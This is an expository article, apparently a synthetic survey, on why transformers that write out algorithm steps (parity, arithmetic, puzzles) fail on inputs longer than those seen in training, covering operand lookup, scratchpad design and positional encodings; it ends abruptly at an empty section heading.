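# Length generalization failures of transformers executing written algorithms

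## What it means for a transformer to execute a written algorithm

A transformer is a neural network that takes a sequence of symbols, called tokens, and predicts the next one. Most large language models are transformers. Researchers can train or prompt a transformer to solve a problem by writing out each step of an algorithm, as a pupil does with long addition. The model often gets every step right on short problems, but it may fail on longer ones that need only more of the same steps. Success on inputs longer than any seen in training is called length generalization.

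*Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count* (Cho, Cha and colleagues, 2024) cites length generalization failures as support for the view that models may rely on shortcuts, which are rules that give right answers at the training lengths but are not the stated procedure. Whether the failures support this view depends on how a transformer produces a step and on what "executing" a step means.

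### How a transformer picks the next token

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. The network turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), passes the vectors through a fixed stack of layers, and outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software running the model picks one token, appends it to the sequence, and runs the stack again. In experiments on algorithms, researchers usually pick the most probable token each time because only one continuation is correct.

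Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions, and a small feed-forward network (an MLP) then transforms the vector at each position separately. For attention, the layer computes a query, a key and a value from every token's vector. The query works like a search term, the key like a label on a file, and the value like the file's contents. The layer multiplies the current token's query with the key of each token so far, divides the scores by √d_k (d_k is the number of entries in a key), and applies the softmax function, which turns scores into positive weights that sum to 1. The output is the weighted sum of the values:

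Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

A mask gives later tokens a weight of zero, so a prediction can depend only on what comes before it. If one key matches the query far better than the rest, nearly all the weight goes to that key's token, and the layer in effect looks that token up.

A single attention operation computes a weighted sum over the earlier tokens, so shuffling them doesn't change the result. Vaswani and colleagues therefore added a positional encoding to each token's vector, which marks the token's position using sine and cosine waves of different frequencies. Later models use other ways of encoding position.

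*Why Are Positional Encodings Nonessential for Deep Autoregressive Transformers?* (Irie, 2025) shows that transformers with two or more masked layers can tell token orders apart without explicit positional encodings, while a single layer cannot. For the sequences a b c and b a c, the first layer receives the same set of tokens at the third position. At the first position, it receives only a in one case and only b in the other, so its results there differ, and the second layer can read that difference. Executing a written algorithm requires a stronger ability than telling two orders apart, such as fetching exactly the 23rd token of a long input.

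### Why the steps have to go into the text

A transformer with a fixed stack of layers does the same amount of computation before each token, regardless of the problem's difficulty, so it is poorly suited to running a loop once per input symbol. *Show Your Work* (Nye, Andreassen et al., 2021) proposed keeping the network as it is and changing the task so that the model writes its intermediate results as text before it answers. The paper called this text a scratchpad, though "chain of thought" is now the more common name. For 29 + 57, the scratchpad records that 9 + 7 gives 6 with carry 1, then that 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8 with carry 0, and then the answer, 86. For Python programs, it lists each line as it runs, with the values of the variables, so the body of a loop that runs twice appears twice in the text.

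Nye and colleagues fine-tuned models on additions of one to eight digits and tested them on nine and ten. The models failed completely on the longer sums without a scratchpad, but with one they improved steadily as model size grew. To test whether the scratchpad merely supplies richer training data, the researchers took models trained with a scratchpad, trained them further to answer directly, and found no significant benefit from the earlier training. This suggests that models have to write out the steps to get the gain.

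*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) treats each intermediate token as a kind of recurrent state that carries information from one run of the network to the next. If the number of steps grows in proportion to the input length, a transformer can simulate any finite automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed number of states as it reads. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) gives a stronger result. With T written steps, a transformer of constant depth can solve any problem that a Boolean circuit of T gates can solve.

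*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measured this limit in small transformers that had to multiply a sequence of elements from A₅, a group of 60 elements in which the order of multiplication matters. Without a scratchpad, a model with two layers computed the running product correctly for about 8 elements, one with four layers for about 30, and one with eight layers for about 110. Models that wrote down every running product reached an accuracy of 1.000 at all lengths up to 128. Models that wrote down only every second product, or fewer, did no better than guessing.

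Parity, the running example below, is an easier kind of task. A network can find out whether a string of bits holds an odd number of ones by counting the ones in parallel and checking whether the total is odd. Whether a single pass could do this at every length depends on how precisely the network stores its numbers. He and colleagues let the precision grow slowly with the input, and under that assumption their theory does not rule out perfect accuracy on counting tasks of this kind. With a fixed number of bits per number, a single pass cannot compute parity at every length. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* proves that a constant-depth transformer without written steps then solves only problems in a class called AC⁰, and parity is known to lie outside it. On strings of limited length, though, a model can still count instead of going step by step,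 so parity is useful for testing which of the two it does.

### One step, taken apart

The example comes from *Your Context Is Not an Array* (Ebrahimi, Panchal and Memisevic, 2024). The input is 1 0 1 0 0 1 1, followed by an end mark. The scratchpad is 1 1 0 0 0 1 0, where each bit is the parity of the input so far, 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even. The last bit is the answer, which is 0 because the input has four ones.

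| Step | Current bit | Old state | New state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 (start) | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Ebrahimi and colleagues split a step into three operations. The model has to find the current bit (operand lookup), read the old parity, and combine the two by XOR, which gives 1 if they differ and 0 if they agree (state update). At the end, the model also has to recognise that the procedure is finished (stopping).

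Some of these operations are much harder than others. The old parity is the last token written, and XOR has only four cases to learn. Operand lookup is harder because the input contains four identical ones and three identical zeros, and nothing about the symbol 1 marks it as the third bit. The model needs lookup by position, which finds a token by where it stands in the sequence, rather than lookup by content, which finds a token by matching a symbol at or next to it. Ebrahimi and colleagues argue that attention, especially after training on ordinary language, is suited to matching content and poor at finding exact positions. Placing visible labels, known as index hints, beside the bits lets the model use lookup by content instead.

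*Iteration Head* (Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues, 2024) shows how a small transformer does the lookup. In the general scheme, s_t = F(s_{t−1}, x_t), the new state is a function of the old state and the current input. For parity, F is XOR. In the example, the seven bits occupy positions 1 to 7, the end mark position 8, and the first two states positions 9 and 10. To write the third state, the first attention layer finds the end mark by its content and copies its position, 8. The first MLP combines this with the latest token's position, 10, to compute 10 − 8 + 1 = 3. The second attention layer then fetches the token at position 3, and the second MLP applies F. The operand is therefore always as many tokens before the latest token as the input has bits, here seven.

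Cabannes and colleagues first described this circuit in theory, then found its attention pattern in two-layer models trained on inputs of up to 32 bits. They also showed that the update can be changed without changing the lookup. A model trained only to copy its input reached 100% accuracy on parity after they retrained only the second MLP.

How a model can determine when to stop depends on the task. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, trained transformers to count from one number to another, so that the prompt 2 5 leads to 2 3 4 5 and an end token. A model can stop there by matching content, because the last number it has to write is the 5 in the prompt. In the parity scratchpad, the final 0 looks like every other 0, so the model has to track whether it has written as many states as there were bits.

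### What "longer" can mean

Most experiments on length generalization train a model on inputs up to some length and test it on longer ones. The strictest common score is exact match, which Zhou and colleagues define as 1 if the entire output is correct and 0 otherwise. The choice of score matters when comparing results, because the success rate of random guessing depends on it. Cho and colleagues grade parity on the final bit alone, so guessing is correct 50% of the time. Under exact match, random guessing on the seven-bit example would succeed once in 128 tries on average.

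"Length" can refer to several quantities. In the parity example, the number of input bits, the number of steps and the depth of dependency (the longest chain of results in which each depends on the one before) are all seven, so if a model fails on a longer string, we can't tell which of them caused the failure. Other designs separate these quantities.

In *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models* (2022), Anil, Wu and colleagues kept the input at 30 bits and varied only the number of ones, which is the number of times the parity flips. Models trained to answer without a scratchpad on strings with 10 to 20 ones were perfect within that range and no better than chance outside it, even though the inputs were no longer. The researchers interpret this to mean that the models had learned to count ones. In a second task, models had to find the value of a variable at the end of a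 short program. They could handle programs with more lines than any in training as long as the depth of dependency stayed within the training range. This success would count as length generalization if length were measured in lines, but not if it were measured in dependency depth.

An arithmetic problem can get longer by including more numbers or by having more digits in each number. Cho and colleagues train on sums of up to ten numbers with up to ten digits each, and test on sums of up to thirty numbers with up to thirty digits each. Their scratchpad writes a running total after each number, so more numbers add steps, while more digits make each step longer.

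The distance to an operand can also grow. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (Panda, Kadasi et al., 2026) tested 15 language models on explicit arithmetic procedures in which each line combines two earlier results. Average accuracy fell from 63% on 5-step procedures to 20% on 95-step procedures. It dropped by a further 23.85 percentage points when lines could use results from up to seven steps back instead of only the most recent. These were off-the-shelf models given instructions, and the study did not control the maximum length they had seen in training, so it measures how accuracy declines with length but does not establish where the training range ended.

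### Three senses of executing the steps

The statement that a model "executes the steps it writes" can mean three things, and the later sections test them separately.

In the weakest sense, a transformer executes a written algorithm if the steps it writes are correct. Testing this requires comparing those steps with a correct trace, because a model can reach the right answer through wrong steps. Nye and colleagues measured the accuracy of both outputs and traces for Python programs. Their scratchpad model with the least training data produced the right output for 24.6% of the test examples but a fully correct trace for only 6.7%. With much more data, it produced the right output for 46.0% and a fully correct trace for 41.9%.

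In the second sense, each written step causally depends on the operands it names. A model can write correct steps without this dependence, by recounting the ones from the beginning of the input for every bit it writes. An experimenter can distinguish the two cases by changing the second state in the example from 1 to 0 and letting the model continue. A model that builds on its own last state will write 1 1 1 0 1 for the remaining steps, while one that recounts from the input will still write 0 0 0 1 0.

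Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, ran a test of this kind on chains of two to six lookups among invented words. They replaced the network's internal activations at a written step, rather than the text itself, with activations from a run in which that step had a different result. They used only runs that had ended in a correct answer before the intervention, and a step passed only if the final answer changed to the one the swap implied. In Qwen3-4B, 76.9% of steps passed. Swapping the underlying fact in the prompt succeeded in only 83% of cases, so most of the shortfall from 100% may come from the method. In Qwen3-1.7B, 54.8% of steps passed, falling from 68% on chains of two to 30% on chains of six. Editing the visible text gave a higher figure, 88.2% for Qwen3-4B, so the two kinds of intervention are not interchangeable.

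In the third and most demanding sense, the model applies the same internal rule at every length. Zhou and colleagues point out that this is possible in principle, since one fixed set of weights defines a function on sequences of any length. A model could satisfy the second sense but not this one if, for instance, its lookup fetched the right bit at positions 1 to 20 by a method that does not extend to position 21.

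Checking the third sense requires looking inside the network. In *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) described parity as an automaton with two states, odd and even, and examined models trained on the harder A₅ products. They swapped activations one component at a time to find which parts of the network were responsible for each written step, and found that these parts were nearly the same from one step to the next. Many neurons in the last layers responded to a particular resulting state, regardless of which combination of old state and input had led to it. We would expect both findings if the model reused a single rule across the steps of a problem. The third sense requires this reuse to extend from short inputs to inputs longer than any in training.

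## How step-by-step execution breaks on longer inputs

Much of the evidence on how individual steps fail comes from experiments that Anil and colleagues ran in 2022, including the 30-bit parity test described above. They used LaMDA, a family of transformers that Google had pretrained on ordinary text. Current models are far stronger, so the accuracy figures don't reflect what AI can do now. The experiments are still useful because the researchers chose the training lengths and could compare every written step with the correct one.

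### Larger models failed in the same way

Anil and colleagues defined a problem's length as the number of changes that a starting state goes through, and they chose two tasks that fit this definition, parity and Boolean variable assignment. In Boolean variable assignment, the input is a short Python program whose lines set variables to true or false, and the answer is the final value of one variable. For example, a program might set a to true and b to false, replace b with "a or b", replace a with "not b", and print a. Keeping track of a and b line by line gives the answer, false.

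In the first experiment, the researchers fine-tuned four LaMDA models (trained them further on examples of the task) to give the answer without any steps. The models had 244 million, 422 million, 1 billion and 64 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. For variable assignment, the training programs had 3 to 8 operations and the test programs had up to 19. For parity, the paper's main text lists training lengths of 10 to 21 bits for this experiment, while the appendix describes a parity dataset with 3 to 20 bits. In either case, the test strings of 22 to 40 bits were longer than any in training.

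All four models were perfect or nearly perfect at the training lengths but got much worse on longer inputs. The largest model had about 260 times as many parameters as the smallest but did not perform consistently better.

To test how much of the procedure models still followed on longer programs, the researchers also trained models on programs with the lines in random order. Such programs can't be executed, but they still contain some cues to the answer, such as "or" giving true more often than "and" does. On programs longer than those in training, these models did about as well as models trained on intact programs. Any above-chance accuracy that the models trained on intact programs kept at those lengths may therefore not have come from executing the programs.

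Accuracy at the training lengths did not predict accuracy on longer inputs. Anil and colleagues trained the same architecture on the same parity data with different learning rates and batch sizes, two settings that control how training adjusts the network. The resulting models fitted strings of familiar length about equally well but differed widely on longer ones, where larger learning rates usually did best. Evidently, several rules fit the short strings but gave different answers on long ones, and the learning rate and batch size helped determine which rule a model learned.

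### Counting ones instead of going bit by bit

The 30-bit experiment suggests what one of these rules was. Outside the training range of 10 to 20 ones, the models' average accuracy was at chance, but it was close to 100% for some numbers of ones and 0% for others. The researchers explain that when a string had many more ones than zeros, or many more zeros than ones, the models tended to give the same answer every time. A model that answers 1 whenever ones dominate will be right about a string with 25 ones and wrong about a string with 26.

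A model that computed parity bit by bit would handle a 30-bit string with 25 ones as easily as one with 15, because both take 30 steps and every step is one of the same four XOR cases. A model that has instead learned which totals go with which answers (14 with 0, 15 with 1, 16 with 0) has not learned the answer for 25. According to Anil and colleagues, the models compared their count with thresholds learned in training. In variable assignment, dependency depth mattered more than the number of lines, and the model learned programs with shallow dependencies first.

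However, these models wrote no steps, and training that rewards only the final answer doesn't require a transformer to go through the bits in order. The experiment is good evidence that models that answer directly use a shortcut. A model that has learned to write down every running parity might behave quite differently, so the researchers tested that too.

### With a scratchpad, even the early steps go wrong

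For parity, the scratchpad was the list of running parities from the example above. For variable assignment, the model copied the program and added a comment after each line with the variable's new value. Nye and colleagues had reported some success on longer additions with this kind of training. Anil and colleagues found little success on their two tasks, where accuracy fell beyond the training lengths much as it had without a scratchpad.

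The final answer alone doesn't show where the written procedure broke down, so the researchers measured how often every state up to a given point was correct. They moved that point from the first few states to the end, and did this for parity strings of different lengths.

Anil and colleagues found that when the input was longer than any in training, the model made mistakes even in the early steps, whose step numbers it had seen many times. Occasional slips in an otherwise correct procedure don't explain this. If they were the only problem, the first ten states should be about as accurate on a 35-bit string as on a 15-bit string, and the extra errors should come later, as slips accumulate.

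The scratchpad's layout may explain this, because the distance to the operand equals the number of input bits. To write the third state, the model has to look back 15 tokens for a 15-bit string and 35 tokens for a 35-bit string. It has seen the step number and the XOR in training, but the lookup distance is new from the first step. Anil and colleagues likewise concluded that attention failed to pick out the relevant part of the input.

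### What padding and masking revealed

The researchers considered two possible causes, one of which was the distance between tokens. LaMDA's positional encoding comes from T5, an earlier Google transformer, and adds a learned number to each attention score depending on how far apart two tokens are. Distances are grouped into ranges, and the number for a range that never occurs in training stays untrained.

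The other suspected cause was the end token, the special symbol with which a model finishes its output. *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (Newman, Hewitt and colleagues, 2020) compared networks that learned to predict an end token with networks that did not. Both were forced to write outputs of the correct length, so neither could fail by stopping early. The networks without an end token still did much better, which shows that end tokens can damage the content of an output as well as its length. On a bracket-closing task, they handled sequences ten times longer than those in training. Newman and colleagues found that learning when to stop had led the other networks to organise their internal states by position in the sequence, even where position was irrelevant.

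Anil and colleagues tested both suspects with a single change. They added dummy tokens to the left and right of the bits, and the same number to the left and right of the states, so that every input had the same total length. With twelve places, the running example becomes:

- input: - - - 1 0 1 0 0 1 1 - -
- scratchpad: - - - 1 1 0 0 0 1 0 - -

With the padding, each operand lies twelve tokens behind the latest token, whether the string has four real bits or twelve, and the output always ends at the same place. The padding helped, but the models still failed badly on longer strings, so unfamiliar distances and premature end tokens were not the whole problem. Because the padding removed both difficulties at once, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from each.

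One thing still differs between a short and a long string after padding, namely the number of real bits. A long string has more zeros and ones that the model must ignore while it fetches the one it needs. The researchers call these distractors, and they tested them by training four models on parity. One model saw the padded format unchanged. For another, they blanked out every earlier state except the last. For a third, they blanked out every input bit except the operand, and for the fourth they did both. When the fourth model had to write the fourth state of the running example, it saw only this:

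- input: x x x 0 x x x
- scratchpad so far: x x 0

Length generalization was perfect with all distractors gone. Distractors in the input did more harm than distractors in the scratchpad. This fits the earlier argument that operand lookup is the hard part of a step.

Masking all but the two relevant bits removes the need to search, so the model only has to combine them. A transformer can evidently learn this state update in a form that works at every length tested. This is less direct evidence about the original model, because each of the four models was trained with its own kind of masking. We can't be sure that the model without masks learned an equally good update and only applied it to the wrong bits. But its failure on early steps and the gain from masking both suggest that the problem is lookup.

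Later work has improved length generalization on parity by making the lookup easier. In *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024), each scratchpad entry contains a pointer to the current bit, the value of that bit and the running parity, so the model can compute an entry from the question and the previous entry alone. The researchers trained on up to 30 bits, tested on up to 60, and report that this format makes length generalization possible. Cho and colleagues kept the scratchpad of Anil and colleagues and improved length generalization by changing the position IDs.

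### Short examples in the prompt worked better

Anil and colleagues also tested few-shot prompting, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and instead puts a few solved examples in the prompt for the model to follow. They used a LaMDA model with 128 billion parameters and rewrote parity as a story about a coin. Each numbered line of the question names a person and states whether that person flips the coin. The scratchpad covers the lines in order, with entries such as "(3) After Ward flips, coin becomes heads."

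The model saw examples of only a few flips but wrote correct scratchpads of up to 20 steps. It made mistakes, but its accuracy at 20 flips was still well above chance. Earlier work on the same coin problem stopped at four flips and let the model count the flips before deciding whether the total was odd. Here the model had to update the coin's state after each flip.

The researchers describe this as matching a template of variable length. The examples show what one line of the solution looks like, and the model repeats that line as many times as the question requires, filling in a new name and state each time. Fine-tuning on short strings did not produce this flexibility, even with a million training examples.

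The coin story also complicates the comparison because it makes the lookup easier than bare bits do. Every line has a number and a name that appear again in the scratchpad, so the model can find its place by content. The labels can't be the whole explanation, though. When Anil and colleagues fine-tuned the model on coin scratchpads without examples in the prompt, it did better than the original model on short problems and worse on the longest ones. Both models had the labels, but fine-tuning seems to have made the model less able to use them on long problems.

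Fine-tuning with examples in the prompt gave the best results on the coin task at both short and long lengths. This model's per-step error stayed roughly constant from the beginning of the scratchpad to the end, while the error rate of a model fine-tuned without examples jumped as soon as the problems became longer than those in training. Even a constant error rate makes many long answers wrong, but we would expect one from a procedure that keeps working with occasional slips.

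On variable assignment, however, fine-tuning with examples in the prompt generalized no better than fine-tuning without them. Anil and colleagues suggest that the results differed because LaMDA could already do the coin task well from prompting alone, so fine-tuning only had to improve an existing skill, whereas the model had to learn variable assignment from the short training examples. To test this, they wrote the coin problem in an artificial style that the model handled badly before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning with examples in the prompt then failed on longer coin problems too, which fits their explanation. This is only one check, and they left a fuller test to later work.

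### Larger puzzles in 2026

In *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models*, Mannem, Mahjabin and colleagues (2026) removed the growing scratchpad. They trained small transformers on optimal solutions to four puzzles, split into single steps, so that the model learned to write the next state from the current state and the goal. At test time, a program gave the model each state it had written as its next input. The model therefore never had to find its place in a long record of earlier steps, but an incorrect state would give the next step the wrong starting point.

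The size of a puzzle, N, is the number of blocks, disks, checkers per colour or pairs of travellers. The two models were a T5 with 60 million parameters and GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, with 124 million. They were trained on puzzles of sizes 1 to 7, then tested on unseen puzzles of those sizes and on puzzles of sizes 8 to 10. The table shows the share of puzzles the pretrained versions solved after fine-tuning.

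| Puzzle | Model | Sizes 1–7 | Sizes 8–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block World | T5 | 97.27% | 81.00% |
| Block World | GPT-2 | 24.55% | 0.00% |
| Tower of Hanoi | T5 | 11.11% | 0.00% |
| Tower of Hanoi | GPT-2 | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Checkers Jumping | T5 and GPT-2 | 1.11% | 0.10% |
| River Crossing | T5 and GPT-2 | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Only Block World gives much evidence about length generalization, because a model has to succeed at the training sizes before we can test whether it succeeds at larger ones. In Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, T5 solved one of nine unseen puzzles, a single-disk puzzle that took one move. In Checkers Jumping, the only solved puzzles started in their goal position. In River Crossing, neither model solved any puzzles, despite low training loss.

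Mannem and colleagues attribute these failures partly to long solutions, since a Tower of Hanoi with N disks takes 2^N − 1 moves. Solution length can't explain why T5 failed with two disks, which take three moves. A shortage of data may have mattered more, because the benchmark contains only 42 Tower of Hanoi puzzles of sizes 1 to 7, including the test puzzles.

In Block World, the player rearranges stacks of labelled blocks and may move only the top block of a stack. T5 solved more than 93% of puzzles at every size up to 7, 84% at sizes 8 and 9, and 75% at size 10. The researchers took this gradual decline as a sign that T5 had learned a rule instead of memorising solutions. Memorisation can't easily explain how T5 solved 81% of the puzzles that were larger than any in training.

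But the larger Block World puzzles did not need more steps. Calculated from the benchmark's counts of puzzles and moves, the average solution has 9.05 moves at size 7, 9.15 at size 8, 8.61 at size 9 and 8.37 at size 10. The state did grow, with more blocks to read and copy at every step. Since accuracy fell while the number of steps hardly changed, the individual steps must have become less reliable. This resembles the parity result, in which a longer input caused errors even in the early steps.

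GPT-2's failures in Block World changed with puzzle size. At the training sizes, 80.7% were loops, in which it made legal moves but returned to a state it had already visited. On larger puzzles, 91.4% were illegal moves. GPT-2 mostly followed the rule for legal moves at the training sizes but did not generalize it to larger puzzles.

Mannem and colleagues blame GPT-2's causal attention mask. The current state comes before the goal in the input, so GPT-2 processes the state without access to the goal, while T5 reads both together. The mask may well contribute, but GPT-2 can still attend to both when it writes the next state. A simple test would be to train GPT-2 with the goal first, but they do not report one.

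### Wrong lookup, wrong update, wrong stopping

Each of the three operations in a step can fail, and it is not always easy to tell which one did. Suppose a model is writing the third state of the running example, where the current bit is 1 and the old parity is 1. If it fetches the neighboring 0 by mistake, it writes 1 instead of 0. If it fetches the correct bit but gets the XOR wrong, it also writes 1. If all later steps are correct, both mistakes produce the scratchpad 1 1 1 1 1 0 1, so a reader can't tell from the text alone which one occurred.

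A more explicit scratchpad can separate wrong lookups from wrong updates. In the coin task, an entry with the wrong person's name is a wrong lookup, and an entry with the right name and action but the wrong side of the coin is a wrong update. *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) used such a task to classify errors in open language models on problems of 10 to 50 steps. At 50 steps, 78.6% of the errors came from recalling the wrong name. Across the paper's tasks, one or two kinds of error accounted for most of the decline in accuracy as problems grew longer, while all other errors combined changed little.

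Li and colleagues also looked inside the models where errors occurred and found signals for both the correct token and the wrong one. Switching off a single attention head often restored the correct output. In these cases, the model still had the information it needed, but another signal had outweighed it. These were ready-made models, so we don't know which problem lengths their training data included.

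Wrong updates are harder to isolate, because a model may do each operation well separately but fail when it has to combine them. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested models on looking up numbers in a dictionary and adding them to a running total. The models were almost perfect at lookup alone and at addition alone, but they made errors when they had to maintain the total while looking up new numbers.

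*Exposing Weaknesses of Large Reasoning Models through Graph Algorithm Problems* (2026) classifies errors more finely for models that solve problems about networks of nodes and links. Its "state update error" corresponds to a wrong update, and its "graph memorization error", in which a model misremembers the network, is close to a wrong lookup. It also covers errors in checking conditions, such as the condition for leaving a loop, and has a separate class for choosing the wrong algorithm. That last error can't occur in the parity experiments because the training examples fix the procedure.

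A model may stop too early or continue after the last step. In Block World, early stops made up 37.5% of T5's failures on the larger puzzles, and most of the rest were loops. Panda and colleagues found early answers and traces with too few steps among the common failures on their arithmetic procedures. Models rarely recovered from a wrong first answer, so counting a problem as solved if any later answer was right barely changed the scores.

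A trace with too few steps can mean that the model stopped too soon or that it lost its place and skipped steps in the middle. Checking only the final answer can miss the error. In the running example, a model that stops after five states answers 0, which is correct, even though it hasn't read the last two bits.

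## Positions never seen in training

The simplest explanation for failed lookups is that longer inputs contain positions, or distances between tokens, that never occurred in training. Each token has a position ID, normally 1 for the first token, 2 for the second and so on. Training on inputs of up to 40 tokens never adjusts a weight for ID 41, or for two tokens that are 41 places apart. The padding test by Anil and colleagues suggests that this can't be the whole explanation for parity, but it covered only one way of encoding position, and encodings differ greatly in how they treat unfamiliar positions.

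### How models encode position

Let i be the position of the current token and j the position of an earlier one. Attention scores the earlier token by its content, as q_i · k_j / √d_k. Position encodings change either this score or the vectors used to compute it.

| Encoding | What it does | Beyond the training length |
|---|---|---|
| Learned absolute | Adds a trained vector p_i to the token at position i | p_i is untrained |
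| Sinusoidal absolute | Adds sines and cosines of i at fixed frequencies | Every position has a vector, but the network has no practice with the new ones |
| RoPE (rotary) | Rotates the query by iθ and the key by jθ | Familiar distances work as before, while new distances give new combinations of angles |
| ALiBi | Subtracts m(i − j) from the score | The penalty keeps growing with distance |
| T5 relative bias | Adds b(i − j), a number from a trained table | All distances above a threshold share one number |
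| FIRE | Adds f(ψ(i − j) / ψ(max(i, T))) | The input to f stays between 0 and 1 |
| NoPE | Adds nothing | The model has to work out positions itself |

Rotary position embedding (RoPE) splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as a two-dimensional vector, and rotates it by the token's position times a fixed angle θ. If θ is 10°, a query at position 10 rotates by 100° and a key at position 3 by 30°, a difference of 70°. The difference is also 70° for positions 30 and 23, so position affects the attention score only through the distance between the two tokens. Each pair has its own θ, and on long inputs the pairs with the smallest θ reach angles that never occurred in training.

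In ALiBi, m is a fixed positive number that differs between heads, so every head favours recent tokens to some degree. In FIRE, f is a small trained network, ψ(x) = log(cx + 1) compresses large distances, and c and the threshold T are also learned. Dividing by the current position turns a distance into a proportion, so the input to f always stays within its usual range.

A model with no positional encoding (NoPE) can still recover positions because of the causal mask. If a head at position i spreads its attention evenly over all tokens so far, the start token gets a weight of 1/i, which identifies the position. The weights at neighboring positions get closer together as the sequence grows, since 1/7 and 1/8 differ by 0.018 but 1/40 and 1/41 by only 0.0006.

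### One lookup at a fixed distance

Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026), in *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize*, isolated the lookup in a transformer with one layer and one attention head. The model had to copy the token K places before the last one. They trained it on sequences of 8 to 16 tokens and tested it on sequences of up to 48. The vocabulary had 20 tokens, so random guessing is right 5% of the time.

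With K = 1, the learned absolute encoding gave perfect accuracy at the training lengths and about 7% beyond them. Singh and colleagues prove that the vectors for unused positions receive no training signal. On longer inputs, the head kept attending to a fixed position inside the training range, wherever the target was. Neither stretching the table of trained vectors to cover the new positions nor reusing the last trained vector helped.

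With RoPE, the head's attention peaked at the right distance in every run and at every length. Accuracy still slipped from 100% to 83% at 48 tokens, because the softmax has to divide the attention among more tokens. If L is the number of tokens and r is the average weight of a wrong token relative to the target, the target's share is

a = 1 / (1 + (L − 1) r).

With r = 0.01, close to the value Singh and colleagues fitted for K = 3, the share of attention falls from 0.87 at 16 tokens to 0.68 at 48. This dilution can happen even when the model has seen every position in training. It is consistent with the finding by Anil and colleagues that irrelevant bits hurt performance even when padding kept the distances constant.

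ALiBi reached about 97% accuracy at distance K = 1 but only 11% to 13% at K = 2. Its penalty grows with distance and so always favours the nearest token, which means a single head can't use it to pick out the token before that. T5 biases could learn either distance, but their accuracy fell as low as 44% on longer inputs.

### Ten tasks and five encodings

RoPE did well in this experiment but badly in a broader one. *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues, 2023) compared sinusoidal encoding, RoPE, ALiBi, T5 biases and NoPE on ten tasks. The tasks included copying, reversing, addition, sorting, parity and two established tests of following commands. The models had about 107 million parameters, and the researchers trained each one from scratch on a single task. For the tasks they generated themselves, training lengths usually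 went up to 20 and test lengths up to 40.

Nearly all models were perfect or nearly perfect at the training lengths. On longer inputs, NoPE had the best average rank, with T5 biases close behind. ALiBi ranked in the middle, and RoPE and the sinusoidal encoding did poorly.

The distance to the operand probably explains much of the difference between the two RoPE results. In Singh and colleagues' task, the target is always K places back. In copying, each output word is about as far from its source as the list is long, so a list longer than those in training requires a distance the model was not trained on. The distance also grows with input length in the parity scratchpad.

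Kazemnejad and colleagues prove that the first layer of a NoPE model can compute absolute positions and that later layers can turn them into distances. They also compared attention patterns across trained models. NoPE's patterns were closest to those of T5 biases and furthest from those of RoPE and the sinusoidal encoding, so NoPE models seem to learn a form of relative position.

An average rank doesn't show whether the best encoding did well. *Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers* (Shimizu, Taniguchi and Matsuo, 2026) reports a later copying experiment in which NoPE's exact match fell to around 20% at 1.5 times the training length. *How Do Position Encodings Affect Length Generalization?* (Lin, Yao and colleagues) describes models trained to infer a mathematical function from a series of examples. NoPE's errors began to rise at about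 twice the training length, while ALiBi and FIRE were the most stable overall. The order of the examples doesn't matter in that task, which may suit encodings that don't need to find an exact position.

Kazemnejad and colleagues also tested whether the choice of positional encoding still matters when a model uses a scratchpad. Each step in their format could include up to five parts. For 53726 + 1917, the first step contains the digits 6 and 7, the calculation, the result 3, the updated carry of 1 and the remaining input, 5372 + 191. They retrained the models on the mathematical and reasoning tasks with different combinations of these parts, this time with training lengths of up to 8.

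The scratchpad helped only on addition, regardless of encoding or format, and its format strongly affected performance. On addition, models with NoPE or T5 biases did best, and they attended to both nearby and distant tokens. Each step needs both, because the previous carry is close and the original digits may be far away. Models with ALiBi attended mostly to nearby tokens, while those with RoPE or the sinusoidal encoding spread their attention more evenly across distances.

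### A scratchpad that worked only with a recency bias

In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) found a scratchpad that generalizes on parity, but only under an extra condition. They trained models on 40-bit strings and tested them on up to 128 bits. Without a scratchpad, the models had to give the running parity at every position in a single pass, and their accuracy dropped sharply beyond 40 bits.

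The scratchpad placed each state directly after its bit. With the states in brackets, the running example becomes:

1 [1] 0 [1] 1 [0] 0 [0] 0 [0] 1 [1] 1 [0]

To write each state, the model needs only the last two tokens, which are the old state and the current bit. The input supplies each bit just before the model uses it, so the model never has to search for its operand, and the distances to both tokens are the same in a string of any length. If unfamiliar distances were the only obstacle to length generalization, this layout should remove it.

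The layout alone did not improve length generalization. Liu and colleagues explain that a model can ignore the written states and compute each parity from all the bits, as it would without a scratchpad. When they added a recency bias like ALiBi's, which favours nearby tokens, accuracy was perfect at all tested lengths. The bias made the old state and the current bit the easiest tokens to use, and the model learned to update the state step by step.

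Kazemnejad and colleagues also combined ALiBi with a scratchpad on parity, but saw no gain. The difference from Liu and colleagues' result may be due to the scratchpad layout. When the scratchpad comes after the whole input, the model has to retrieve each bit from a distance, and ALiBi's recency bias makes distant tokens harder to attend to. In Liu and colleagues' layout, the information for each step is nearby.

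### Randomized positions

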